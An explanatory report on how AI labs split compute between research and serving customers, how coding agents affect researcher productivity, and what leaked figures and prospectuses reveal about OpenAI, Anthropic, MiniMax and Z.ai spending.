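# How AI Labs Use Their Compute and Researchers, and Whether AI Is Speeding Up Their Work: The Public Evidence

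## The quantities in question: compute, researcher time and research speed

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models from two main inputs. One is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres that the labs rent or own. The other is the working time of their researchers and engineers. Since about 2025, compute has done some of the work that staff used to do, because the labs now use their own models as coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with limited human direction. If the agents help a lab build better models sooner, and the better models make better agents, AI development could speed itself up. In the extreme case, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement.

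To tell how far the process has gone, we need to know how a lab divides its chips, how its researchers spend their hours, and how much faster the research moves as a result. Labs publish little about any of this, and people often use one word for several things.

### From an idea to a released model

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks that go into research and development at a leading lab. It groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. These phases can be used to describe what happens after, for example, a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make the lab's next model better at mathematics.

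The first step is deciding whether to pursue the idea. The researcher argues for it, a team lead weighs it against others, and someone allots it a share of the lab's chips. This takes people's time and almost no compute. So does designing the experiment, when the researcher chooses which models to train, what to compare them with and what result would count as success. Building the experiment means writing the code and assembling the data. This used to take mostly staff time, but with coding agents it takes less staff time and more compute. Assembling the data can also require compute, because labs use existing models to generate synthetic training examples.

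The running phase uses most of the chips. The researcher trains a small model on the new mix, then larger ones if the first result looks good. People still have plenty to do during this phase. Epoch AI's list includes watching runs, restoring the ones that go wrong and keeping large clusters healthy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a small experiment may only require executing the code, whereas engineers must spread a large one over many machines and use rules of thumb and quick interventions to keep it running. In the analysis phase, the researcher works out whether the improvement is real or an accident of the test, which takes judgement and a modest amount of compute for further evaluations. Communication (write-ups, feedback, status reports) takes hardly any compute.

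Many ideas go no further. The lab combines those that survive in a core training run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of its own research organisation, capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. After training, the lab tests the model, releases it and begins to serve it. For as long as anyone uses the model, serving it occupies chips and the engineers who keep the service stable.

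Epoch AI considered arranging its list by the usual stages of a model's life: pre-training on large amounts of data, post-training to refine behaviour, and inference (running the trained model). It decided against this because tasks such as writing experiment code recur at several stages. It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement), but conceded that the ratings are quite subjective. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the list is based on what people do now, and that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like this. OpenAI has nonetheless used the six phases to classify the work of its researchers' agents.

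### Four categories of compute

R&D compute is all the compute a lab uses to develop models. It covers experiments, synthetic data generation, abandoned runs and the training runs that produce released models. A typical use is a "derisking run", a trial that engineers do before committing to a much larger run.

The final training run is the part of R&D compute that directly produces a released model. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that this run occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The quoted cost of training a model often covers only this run. But Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies they could examine. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leading companies could build a similar model for a fraction of the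 original cost.

External inference means running models for customers and free users, as when ChatGPT answers a student's question. Internal inference means running them for the lab's own work, as when an OpenAI researcher asks a coding agent why an experiment crashed.

Some uses of compute are hard to classify. Generating synthetic data involves running a model, but it counts as R&D compute because the output is training material. A company could reasonably record its researchers' use of coding agents as either research or inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the automation of AI research, counted such agents separately and projected that a leading lab would devote 5–10% of its compute to running them, compared with 35% for experiments and 20% for synthetic data. Company figures seldom come with such explicit definitions. Reports of OpenAI's spending in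 2024 separated "training" from "research" compute, but Epoch AI could not establish how the company distinguished them, so it added the two together. The inference spending in the same reports presumably excluded what Microsoft spent on running licensed OpenAI models in its own products.

One can count compute in dollars, chip-hours or FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of waiting, failed jobs and debugging. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, so a lab's split between the two in dollars will differ from its split in FLOP.

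### What a productivity gain can mean

Researchers' time is harder to measure than compute because it isn't metered. Claims about it usually cite an "uplift", the factor by which AI raises someone's output, which means little unless the reader knows what is being compared. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a productivity uplift of 4x among its staff from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what this meant, and he distinguished four possible meanings in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

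- **Serial labour acceleration** is the factor by which everyone at the company would have to work faster, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, for the company to do as well without AI as it does with it.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** puts more staff in place of faster staff: how many times larger would the workforce have to be, with new people much like the present ones and no AI?
- **Acceleration of the current work** is the answer to a simpler question, namely how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
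- **The share of work done by AI** is a proportion, for instance of lines of code, and compares no speeds at all.

A hypothetical researcher's week shows how far these can diverge. Before AI, she worked 40 hours, 20 on coding and 20 on everything else, and each piece of work took her an hour. A coding agent makes her five times faster at coding and no faster at the rest. She keeps the same split of hours, so she now finishes 100 pieces of code and 20 pieces of other work, and the agent writes 90% of the lines. Code is of little use without the thinking around it, so we define the value of her week as the square root of the product of the two quantities. That formula and the fivefold speedup match an example in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

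| Meaning | Calculation for the invented week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of the current work | 120 pieces would take 120 hours by hand, and took 40 | 3x |
| Serial labour acceleration | Value rises from √(20 × 20) = 20 to √(100 × 20) ≈ 45 | about 2.2x |
| Parallel labour acceleration | Staff needed to match a 2.2x faster workforce | about 3.2x, or far more |
| Share of work done by AI | Lines of code that the agent wrote | 90% |

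The parallel figure needs an assumption about how much extra people add, since they have to coordinate and will sometimes duplicate each other's work. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a simple rule that the useful output of a workforce grows with its size raised to some power below one. It sets the power at 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees, so five times the staff get about three times as much done. At that power, if everyone at the lab had a week like the invented one, the lab would need 3.2 times its staff to get as much done without AI. At a power of 0.3, which the paper uses for growth from 4,000 to 200,000 employees, it would need about 15 times its staff.

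The 3x in the table overstates what the researcher has gained. Without the agent she would never have written 100 pieces of code, and she wrote many of them because they now took so little time. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", which someone takes on only because AI has made it faster, and which may be worth far less than the hours it would have taken without AI. The 90% is more misleading. Nothing about her week is ten times better, though the figure might suggest a tenfold gain because she now types a tenth of the lines.

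Real answers show a similar spread. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3x faster with AI but put the change in the value of the work at only 1.4x to 2x. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that people asked how much longer their present work would take without AI might truthfully say anything from 3x to 20x. At the time, he put the serial speedup of engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x.

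Serial labour acceleration is the most useful of the four for judging the pace of research, because it measures AI assistance in a unit labs already understand, their own staff's time. But it compares a lab with a hypothetical one whose staff work faster without AI. Nobody can observe that lab, so any figure for serial acceleration is a judgement. A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that the hypothetical staff would not do the same work as today's, because writing code by hand would still take a lot of effort, and so they would write less of it and do more of other things.

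### From a faster task to faster AI progress

A gain on one task leads to better models only if it makes the researcher faster overall, which must then speed up the research programme, which must in turn raise the rate at which models improve. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

The loss at the first link follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If the invented researcher had kept to her old list of tasks, her 20 hours of coding would have shrunk to 4 and the other 20 hours would have stayed. Her work would have taken 24 hours instead of 40, so making half of it five times faster would have made the whole 1.67x faster. Even an agent that coded instantly would only get her to 20 hours, or 2x.

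But she did not stick to the old list, and by writing more code she reached 2.2x. METR shows that, in general, the gain in value is at least the gain on old tasks and at most the gain on new tasks, provided that people divide their time to get the most value from it and judge correctly where AI helps them. Either condition may fail. For example, people may write code with an agent because it is fun, a possibility that METR researcher Kwa (2026) takes seriously.

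Kwa also gives a reason to doubt that Amdahl's law limits the speedup as much as the calculation implies. If the half of the job outside coding were a strict bottleneck, even an infinitely fast agent could at most double researchers' total code output, because they would have no use for more code than that half could absorb. Anthropic reports a rise several times larger than that, so either the two kinds of work can partly substitute for each other or much of the new code is padding.

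At the second link, researchers are limited by other people and by the supply of chips. Anthropic found that as its staff produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Experiments are the larger constraint. An agent can prepare ten of them in the time one used to take, with almost no human time, but each still needs compute, and a lab whose researchers all become faster at once has the same number of chips as before. Better engineering can ease this by reducing the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI nevertheless expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Coordination could also become a limit. Epoch AI argues that if automation makes research effort grow very quickly, the ability to use so much effort in parallel may matter much more than it has in the past.

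The third link runs from a lab's R&D speedup, meaning faster improvement of its methods, to overall AI progress. The two differ because models also improve when companies train them on more chips and more data, and a coding agent does not directly speed up chip deliveries. In Redwood Research's April 2026 survey of the present situation, Greenblatt estimated that the 1.6x speedup in engineering produced only a 1.15x or 1.2x speedup in overall AI progress. He expected the smaller effect because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is one input to better methods alongside compute for experiments, and better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. These are one informed person's guesses, and he presented them as such. Faster model improvement is also not proof of an R&D speedup, since the lab may simply have bought more chips.

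### Why outsiders want the numbers

Forecasts are sensitive to these quantities. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt wrote that he thought a true 4x serial acceleration at Anthropic was very unlikely, and that his guess was about 1.55x. If he had believed the 4x figure, his median forecast for an AI system able to take over a lab's coding would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

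Safety commitments also depend on these quantities. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of its AI progress as a threshold for the risks of automated research. Greenblatt estimates that a 4x serial acceleration would raise that pace about 1.75x, just short of the threshold. A reader who mistook a 4x result in a staff survey for evidence that the lab was progressing 4x faster would therefore conclude that Anthropic had passed the threshold long ago.

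Governments face similar choices with less information. Chan and colleagues list some of them: what labs should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to set regulatory thresholds that match the real pace of automation. A compute threshold that counts only the final training run leaves out the compute used for experiments, synthetic data and internal agents, where the first signs of automated research would probably appear.

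## Why the allocation is hidden from outsiders

Labs have good reason to know how they use their chips, because they rent them by the hour or buy them outright, and must reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. Chan and colleagues therefore think leading companies probably track their compute meticulously. Labs know much less about how their researchers spend the day, and less still about how much AI speeds up their research. When a number isn't public, the lab may be withholding it or may not have it.

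OpenAI's account of its research organisation leaves out some information the company probably has and some it is still learning to measure. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra class of models for security reasons. It reported that in the following week the chips allocated to Astra in certain training workloads fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Such precise figures suggest that OpenAI keeps detailed records. Fortune (2026) called the post "unusually granular", but OpenAI did not break down its compute between research and customers. In the same post, OpenAI described its efforts to measure the effect of agents on research as "still preliminary".

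### What a breakdown would give away

Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it shows how much compute a company has compared with its rivals and how productively it does research. If two labs release equally good models and one used half as much compute on experiments, its rivals learn that it is better at choosing what to try. A sudden shift of chips towards one training method suggests that the method works, which can spare a competitor many of the experiments needed to find out.

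Outsiders can use a few published percentages to calculate figures that a lab did not disclose. OpenAI also said that the rise in other models' allocation offset about 85% of Astra's decline. If Astra had *A* chips before that week and the other models had *B*, then 0.172*B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of the chips in those workloads, a figure OpenAI did not state.

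Labs used to publish more, at least about final training runs. In 2020 OpenAI published how many operations it took to train GPT-3. In March 2023 it withheld that number and the model's size for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Chan and colleagues date the wider change to 2024, when many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, US developers have not directly reported training compute for their recent models. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training data and the length of training.

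Those omissions matter because outsiders estimate compute from the same details. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If estimators don't know the size of the model and its data, they can work from the hardware and how long the lab used it. If they don't know that either, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know, which gives a much rougher estimate.

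Smaller companies moved in different directions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Several companies had revealed their training compute for the first time for the 2024 edition. One of them, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, reported 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The average score also fell, from 58 to about 41, but that drop is harder to interpret because the set of companies changed and more than half of the questions were new.

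Nine of the questions in 2025 concerned compute, including how much a developer used in total, counting experiments, and how it was divided among teams. OpenAI and Anthropic satisfactorily answered none of them, and Google answered one. IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, answered all nine. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies making very large investments in compute may see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately stay opaque. The answers from IBM and Writer show that a developer can publish such figures, though neither competes at the scale of OpenAI or Google.

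### When one chip does two jobs

Even a lab that decided to publish everything would have to sort its chip-hours into categories, which Chan and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. This is hard partly because the same hardware can serve customers by day and run experiments by night. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, an information scientist at the research organisation RAND, described research and deployment as competing for chips. He wondered whether labs run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. An anonymous commenter on ChinaTalk replied that research teams get a fixed budget in advance and queue enough experiments to use nearly all of it. The commenter offered no evidence, and Heim hadn't seen any load data and was asking for some. OpenAI's August figures show that chips can move between research projects within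 a week, but not whether they also move between research and customers.

Other work fits two categories no matter how good the records are. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The adjustment is training, but producing the attempts is inference, because the model runs much as it would for a customer. Producing them can take a large share of the chip time. A lab that sorts jobs by purpose will therefore count all of this work as training, while a lab that sorts them by what the chips are doing will count most of it as inference.

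Synthetic data raises the same problem, and so does some work for customers. Some developers train on their users' conversations, so an answer a lab generates for a customer may later become training data.

Evaluations are also inference, and their purpose varies. Comparing two experimental models belongs under R&D, while checking that a product already on sale hasn't got worse looks like part of serving customers. A safety team's test of a finished model before release could go under either.

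Staff use of products that the lab also sells is also hard to classify. In its account of how agents are changing work at the company, OpenAI reported that its average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex, its coding agent, and the rest with ChatGPT. This is internal inference, but it isn't research. Counting all staff use as R&D would overstate the company's research compute, while leaving it mixed in with ordinary product traffic would count researchers' agents as customer use.

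An invented lab with 100 chips shows how much these choices matter.

| Use | What the chips do | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Run a model | 50 |
| Pre-training, including experiments | Adjust a model | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning: producing attempts | Run a model | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning: learning from them | Adjust a model | 4 |
| Synthetic data | Run a model | 6 |
| Evaluations | Run a model | 3 |
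| Staff use of the lab's public coding agent | Run a model | 5 |

Inference takes 50% of the lab's chips if the lab counts only use by paying customers and free users, 55% if it also counts use by its staff, and 76% if it counts every chip that is running a model. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw one lab report 50% and another report 76% might wrongly conclude that the second did about half as much research as the first.

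### Labs inside larger companies

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which are companies built around a lab, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger businesses that also need AI chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites a statement by Google that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes companies' use of Gemini, DeepMind's model family, and chips rented to outside customers. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems, which choose what users see. Google's figure therefore doesn't show DeepMind's share of either half.

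At Meta, work on chatbots is hard to separate from work on recommendations even in principle. The systems that choose posts for an Instagram feed are large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, so work on one can contribute to the other. Because outsiders don't know how these companies divide their compute, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives Google DeepMind a range whose top is two and a half times its bottom.

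A lab's models can also run on chips that the lab doesn't control. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't operate the machines. Epoch AI says it is debatable whether this compute counts as OpenAI's, and estimates that including it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. In such arrangements, the developer may not have the information to disclose. Wan and colleagues found that developers who train on rented hardware may depend on the cloud provider for figures such as energy use, and that contracts sometimes forbid disclosure. They now give credit to a developer that says it doesn't have a figure and names the company that does.

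Even when a company publishes its compute spending, the figure may leave out hardware the company owns. The Chinese developer Z.ai disclosed its R&D compute spending when it listed its shares, but according to Denain and Wu, the figure covers fees paid to outside providers and excludes Z.ai's own hardware.

### Hours that nobody logs

Unlike lawyers, salaried researchers don't usually record their hours by task. Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, and they list building it and addressing employees' privacy concerns as future work. A company might also hesitate to publish the results, since a detailed breakdown could reveal its priorities to rivals.

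Even a full record of every researcher's screen would miss the thinking they do elsewhere, such as on the way home, which may be when the useful idea comes. It also wouldn't measure effort. A researcher may find one hour of checking an agent's code more tiring than the three hours she once spent writing her own.

Coding agents make researchers' hours harder to classify. OpenAI's researchers often run several sessions at once. If one of them reads a paper while four agents write code, that hour could count as reading, coding or supervision. The agents leave logs of everything they do, but when OpenAI compared their working time with people's, it used a standard eight-hour workday as its unit, which doesn't show what people did in those hours. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data on agent use covers most but not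 all of the tools.

The effect on research is even harder to measure. OpenAI says that it can easily count code, but that the relationship between code and research progress is uncertain. Measures more closely tied to progress, such as how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, are hard to develop and validate. Even an auditor with access to all of OpenAI's records would have to estimate the company's R&D speedup.

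### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

The labs choose which figures to publish, and they have a stake in how those figures look. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding agents, so reporting that their own researchers get far more done with agents helps advertise their products. Good figures also help with recruitment and investors. OpenAI also had a public goal to meet. In 2025 it said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and in that month it announced, based on its own measurements, that it had succeeded.

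Fortune (2026) pointed to the same kind of interest behind a different OpenAI report, on the use of AI in business. Three of its five authors worked for OpenAI, and the other two were academics paid by OpenAI. The company was then pushing sales to businesses ahead of a planned share listing. The report still found that AI use did not correlate with revenue per employee, which can't have helped those sales. The incentive is a reason to check how a lab reached its figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

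Labs also have reasons to make AI's effect on their work look small. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies' own safety policies add to this pressure. Google DeepMind's policy recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. OpenAI's policy sets a "High" threshold for self-improvement, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Describing its agents as mid-career engineers rather than interns can therefore have consequences for a lab. Individual researchers may also understate AI's role, since admitting that an AI system shaped an important decision could hurt their reputation.

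A lab can satisfy both interests without saying anything false, because the possible measures differ so much. It can tell customers about the growth in code and regulators about the much smaller effect on overall AI progress. In its September post, for example, OpenAI reported fast-growing use of agents but cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those metrics. Other bottlenecks do limit the gain, so the caution is sound and we can't infer a motive from it. We also can't correct for bias by lowering every figure, because some may be too low.

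### How much of the secrecy is justified

OpenAI says that it has to balance transparency against security and proprietary information. Security is a strong reason to withhold some details, such as which clusters hold the newest model, since these would help anyone trying to steal it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the share of compute that went to experiments last year. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to disclose some information, yet both companies publish an outline of how they protect their models from theft, which seems more sensitive.

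The competitive argument for secrecy is better, because the first lab to publish a breakdown would help its rivals and get nothing comparable back. But the argument is much weaker if every lab has to publish. OpenAI wants a requirement that it and other companies publicly track their progress towards AI systems that improve themselves.

Labs can also reasonably worry that people will misread the numbers. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches (trials to find good training settings), $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Writer reported $7–8 million, with about $6 million spent on compute and $1.5 million on R&D. From these figures, Wan and colleagues put the final training run's share of the cost at 20% for IBM and 80% for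 Writer. But IBM's last item combines the final post-training with the experiments that led up to it, so IBM's share could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on how that item is divided. Writer may also have separated final training from R&D differently. Common definitions would remove some of this confusion.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect compute figures in confidence, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. This would address much of the concern about revealing information to competitors. But because so few companies are large, each lab could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a fair amount about the others. The public still couldn't tell whether one lab had automated far more of its research than the rest. A regulator could tell from the confidential reports, but only if the labs record the relevant quantities.

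## Company accounts, prospectuses and outside estimates of compute

Investors, like regulators, ask AI labs for figures. They want to know how labs spend their investment, and the largest share goes on compute. Some of these figures have become public, at first because journalists saw documents meant for investors. Since January 2026, some have also come from prospectuses, which companies must publish before they sell shares on a stock exchange. Separately, analysts have used the power supply of data centres to estimate how many chips the labs use.

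### OpenAI's compute bill in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Less than $500 million of the R&D compute went to final training runs. The totals come from reports in The Information and The New York Times on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years. OpenAI owned hardly any AI hardware at the time, so its cloud bill covered nearly all the compute it used.

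A company that amortises a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so each year's charge is smaller than the sum it paid. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, which turns the $1 billion charge into $2 billion of spending, and added the $3 billion for training, for a total of $5 billion in R&D compute. Final runs make up 9.6% of that total, and other assumptions change the share only modestly. It would be 8% with a three-year period, which raises R&D compute to $6 billion, and 12% with no amortisation.

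The cost of the final runs is less certain, and most of it comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that model's cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. It took the size of the cluster from a third-party estimate and satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The run would have cost about $130 million with 40,000 chips for 90 days at $1.50 per chip-hour, and about $1.2 billion with 100,000 chips for 165 days at $3. The geometric mean of those two figures is about $390 million. Even if the highest figure were right, final runs would have taken only about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute.

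Epoch AI warns that the investor documents are not completely reliable, partly because their figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. It checked them against other reports. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and made heavy losses, which fits a compute bill of around $6 billion. An inference bill of $1.8 billion would also leave a plausible margin of about 50% on serving customers.

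### Two listings in Hong Kong

This did not show whether OpenAI was typical. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their R&D compute spending. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final training runs cost. Denain and Wu compared these estimates with the disclosed spending. They matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later, because labs pay for a model's development some months before its release.

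| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

The R&D totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the companies' own accounts, but the costs of the final runs are estimates. For most models, the starting point is the number of operations the run took. The conversion to dollars is

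cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do in a second if it were never idle. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but slower memory and slower links to other chips. At 25% utilisation, one chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour (3,600 seconds), so the run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6.7 million.

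Neither the utilisation nor the price is public. Denain and Wu assumed that utilisation in ordinary training was between 15% and 35%, and that a chip-hour cost between $1.50 and $3. The same run costs $3.6 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $16.9 million at 15% and $3. To see how these uncertainties combine, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. Each time, they used one price and one utilisation for all the models, because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors therefore don't cancel out across a company's models. If chips cost more than assumed, every run costs more than estimated, but the R&D total in the accounts doesn't change.

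Reinforcement learning is harder to price because the model spends much of the time producing attempts, which uses the chips less fully than ordinary training does. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%. The geometric means of those ranges are about 10% and 3%, so the same number of operations costs roughly three times as much under the appendix's assumption. If the model in the example also had a reinforcement learning stage with a tenth as many operations, that stage would add $1.7 million to its cost at 10% utilisation, or $5.3 million at 3%. The article doesn't reconcile the two ranges. The discrepancy matters most for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which earlier chatbots needed far less of.

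MiniMax's figure is uncertain because the company didn't disclose enough for a precise estimate of the compute used to train its video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu gave a range of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. The top of that range is more than a third of everything MiniMax spent on R&D compute. They considered the median reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12% figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments that went into Hailuo.

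The total may also be wrong. Denain and Wu say MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the four quarters up to September 2025, but a separate Epoch AI comparison of company spending gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters alone. The figures can hardly both be right, because MiniMax would then have spent nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the $141 million covers only nine months, the total for the year was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower than 22.6%.

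None of these problems is likely to overturn the main finding. Final runs would have to cost about five times the estimate at OpenAI, four times at Z.ai and a little over twice at MiniMax to reach half of R&D compute. Only MiniMax's figure is uncertain enough to make that conceivable. The differences between the companies are much less reliable. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai doesn't fit, however, and most of the gap between MiniMax and the other two disappears if Hailuo is excluded. Three companies are also too few to settle whether the expectation is right.

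The prospectuses also show that MiniMax and Z.ai each spent between two and a half and three times as much on R&D compute as on all their employees. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on employees in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. An AI system that did the work of their researchers would save on staff, the smaller of the two costs.

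### Anthropic before its prospectus

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI again had to rely on The Information, which reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI took this to be Anthropic's R&D compute. The Information didn't report a figure for inference, but it did report revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which means the direct costs of serving customers took the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. If those costs were all compute, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference. Total expenses were about $9.7 billion, which would leave about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

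| | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The R&D share is highest at the companies with the fewest paying customers. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in that half-year, so it had little customer demand to serve. A high share doesn't necessarily mean that a lab does an unusual amount of research. Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative, because it is seldom clear from second-hand reports of accounts which accounting rules the company used.

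### What the prospectus added

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic replaced some of this guesswork with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a public sale of shares. Compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure cost another $9.863 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors.

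Anthropic's compute spending in each quarter can be calculated from other accounts of the filing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, reported that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gave the ratio of revenue to compute spending at the end of that year as 0.69. The figures for the remaining quarters can be found by subtraction.

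| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
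| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

The company's figures for the four quarters of 2025 add up to about $7.4 billion. Epoch AI estimated $6.8 billion from press reports ($4.1 billion plus $2.7 billion). The leaked figures were therefore within 10% of the company's own, which is some reason to trust similar leaks about OpenAI. This comparison covers only the totals, so it doesn't confirm that Epoch AI divided the money correctly between research and customers.

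The single expense line doesn't show how the money was divided either. It covers more than the cost of serving customers, as Sacra points out, so it doesn't give a gross margin. But it does limit how much of revenue that cost can have taken. If serving customers had still cost 60% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. In the second quarter it can't have taken more than 48% of revenue, an even lower limit, so the split had changed since 2025, whatever it was then.

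The amount left for research depends on the gross margin, which can't be calculated from the totals. The next table applies four possible margins to the third quarter. It assumes, for simplicity, that the direct cost of serving customers is all compute and is all included in the $9.86 billion.

| Assumed gross margin | Serving customers | Everything else | "Everything else" as a share of compute |
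|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 60% | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
| 70% | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 66% |

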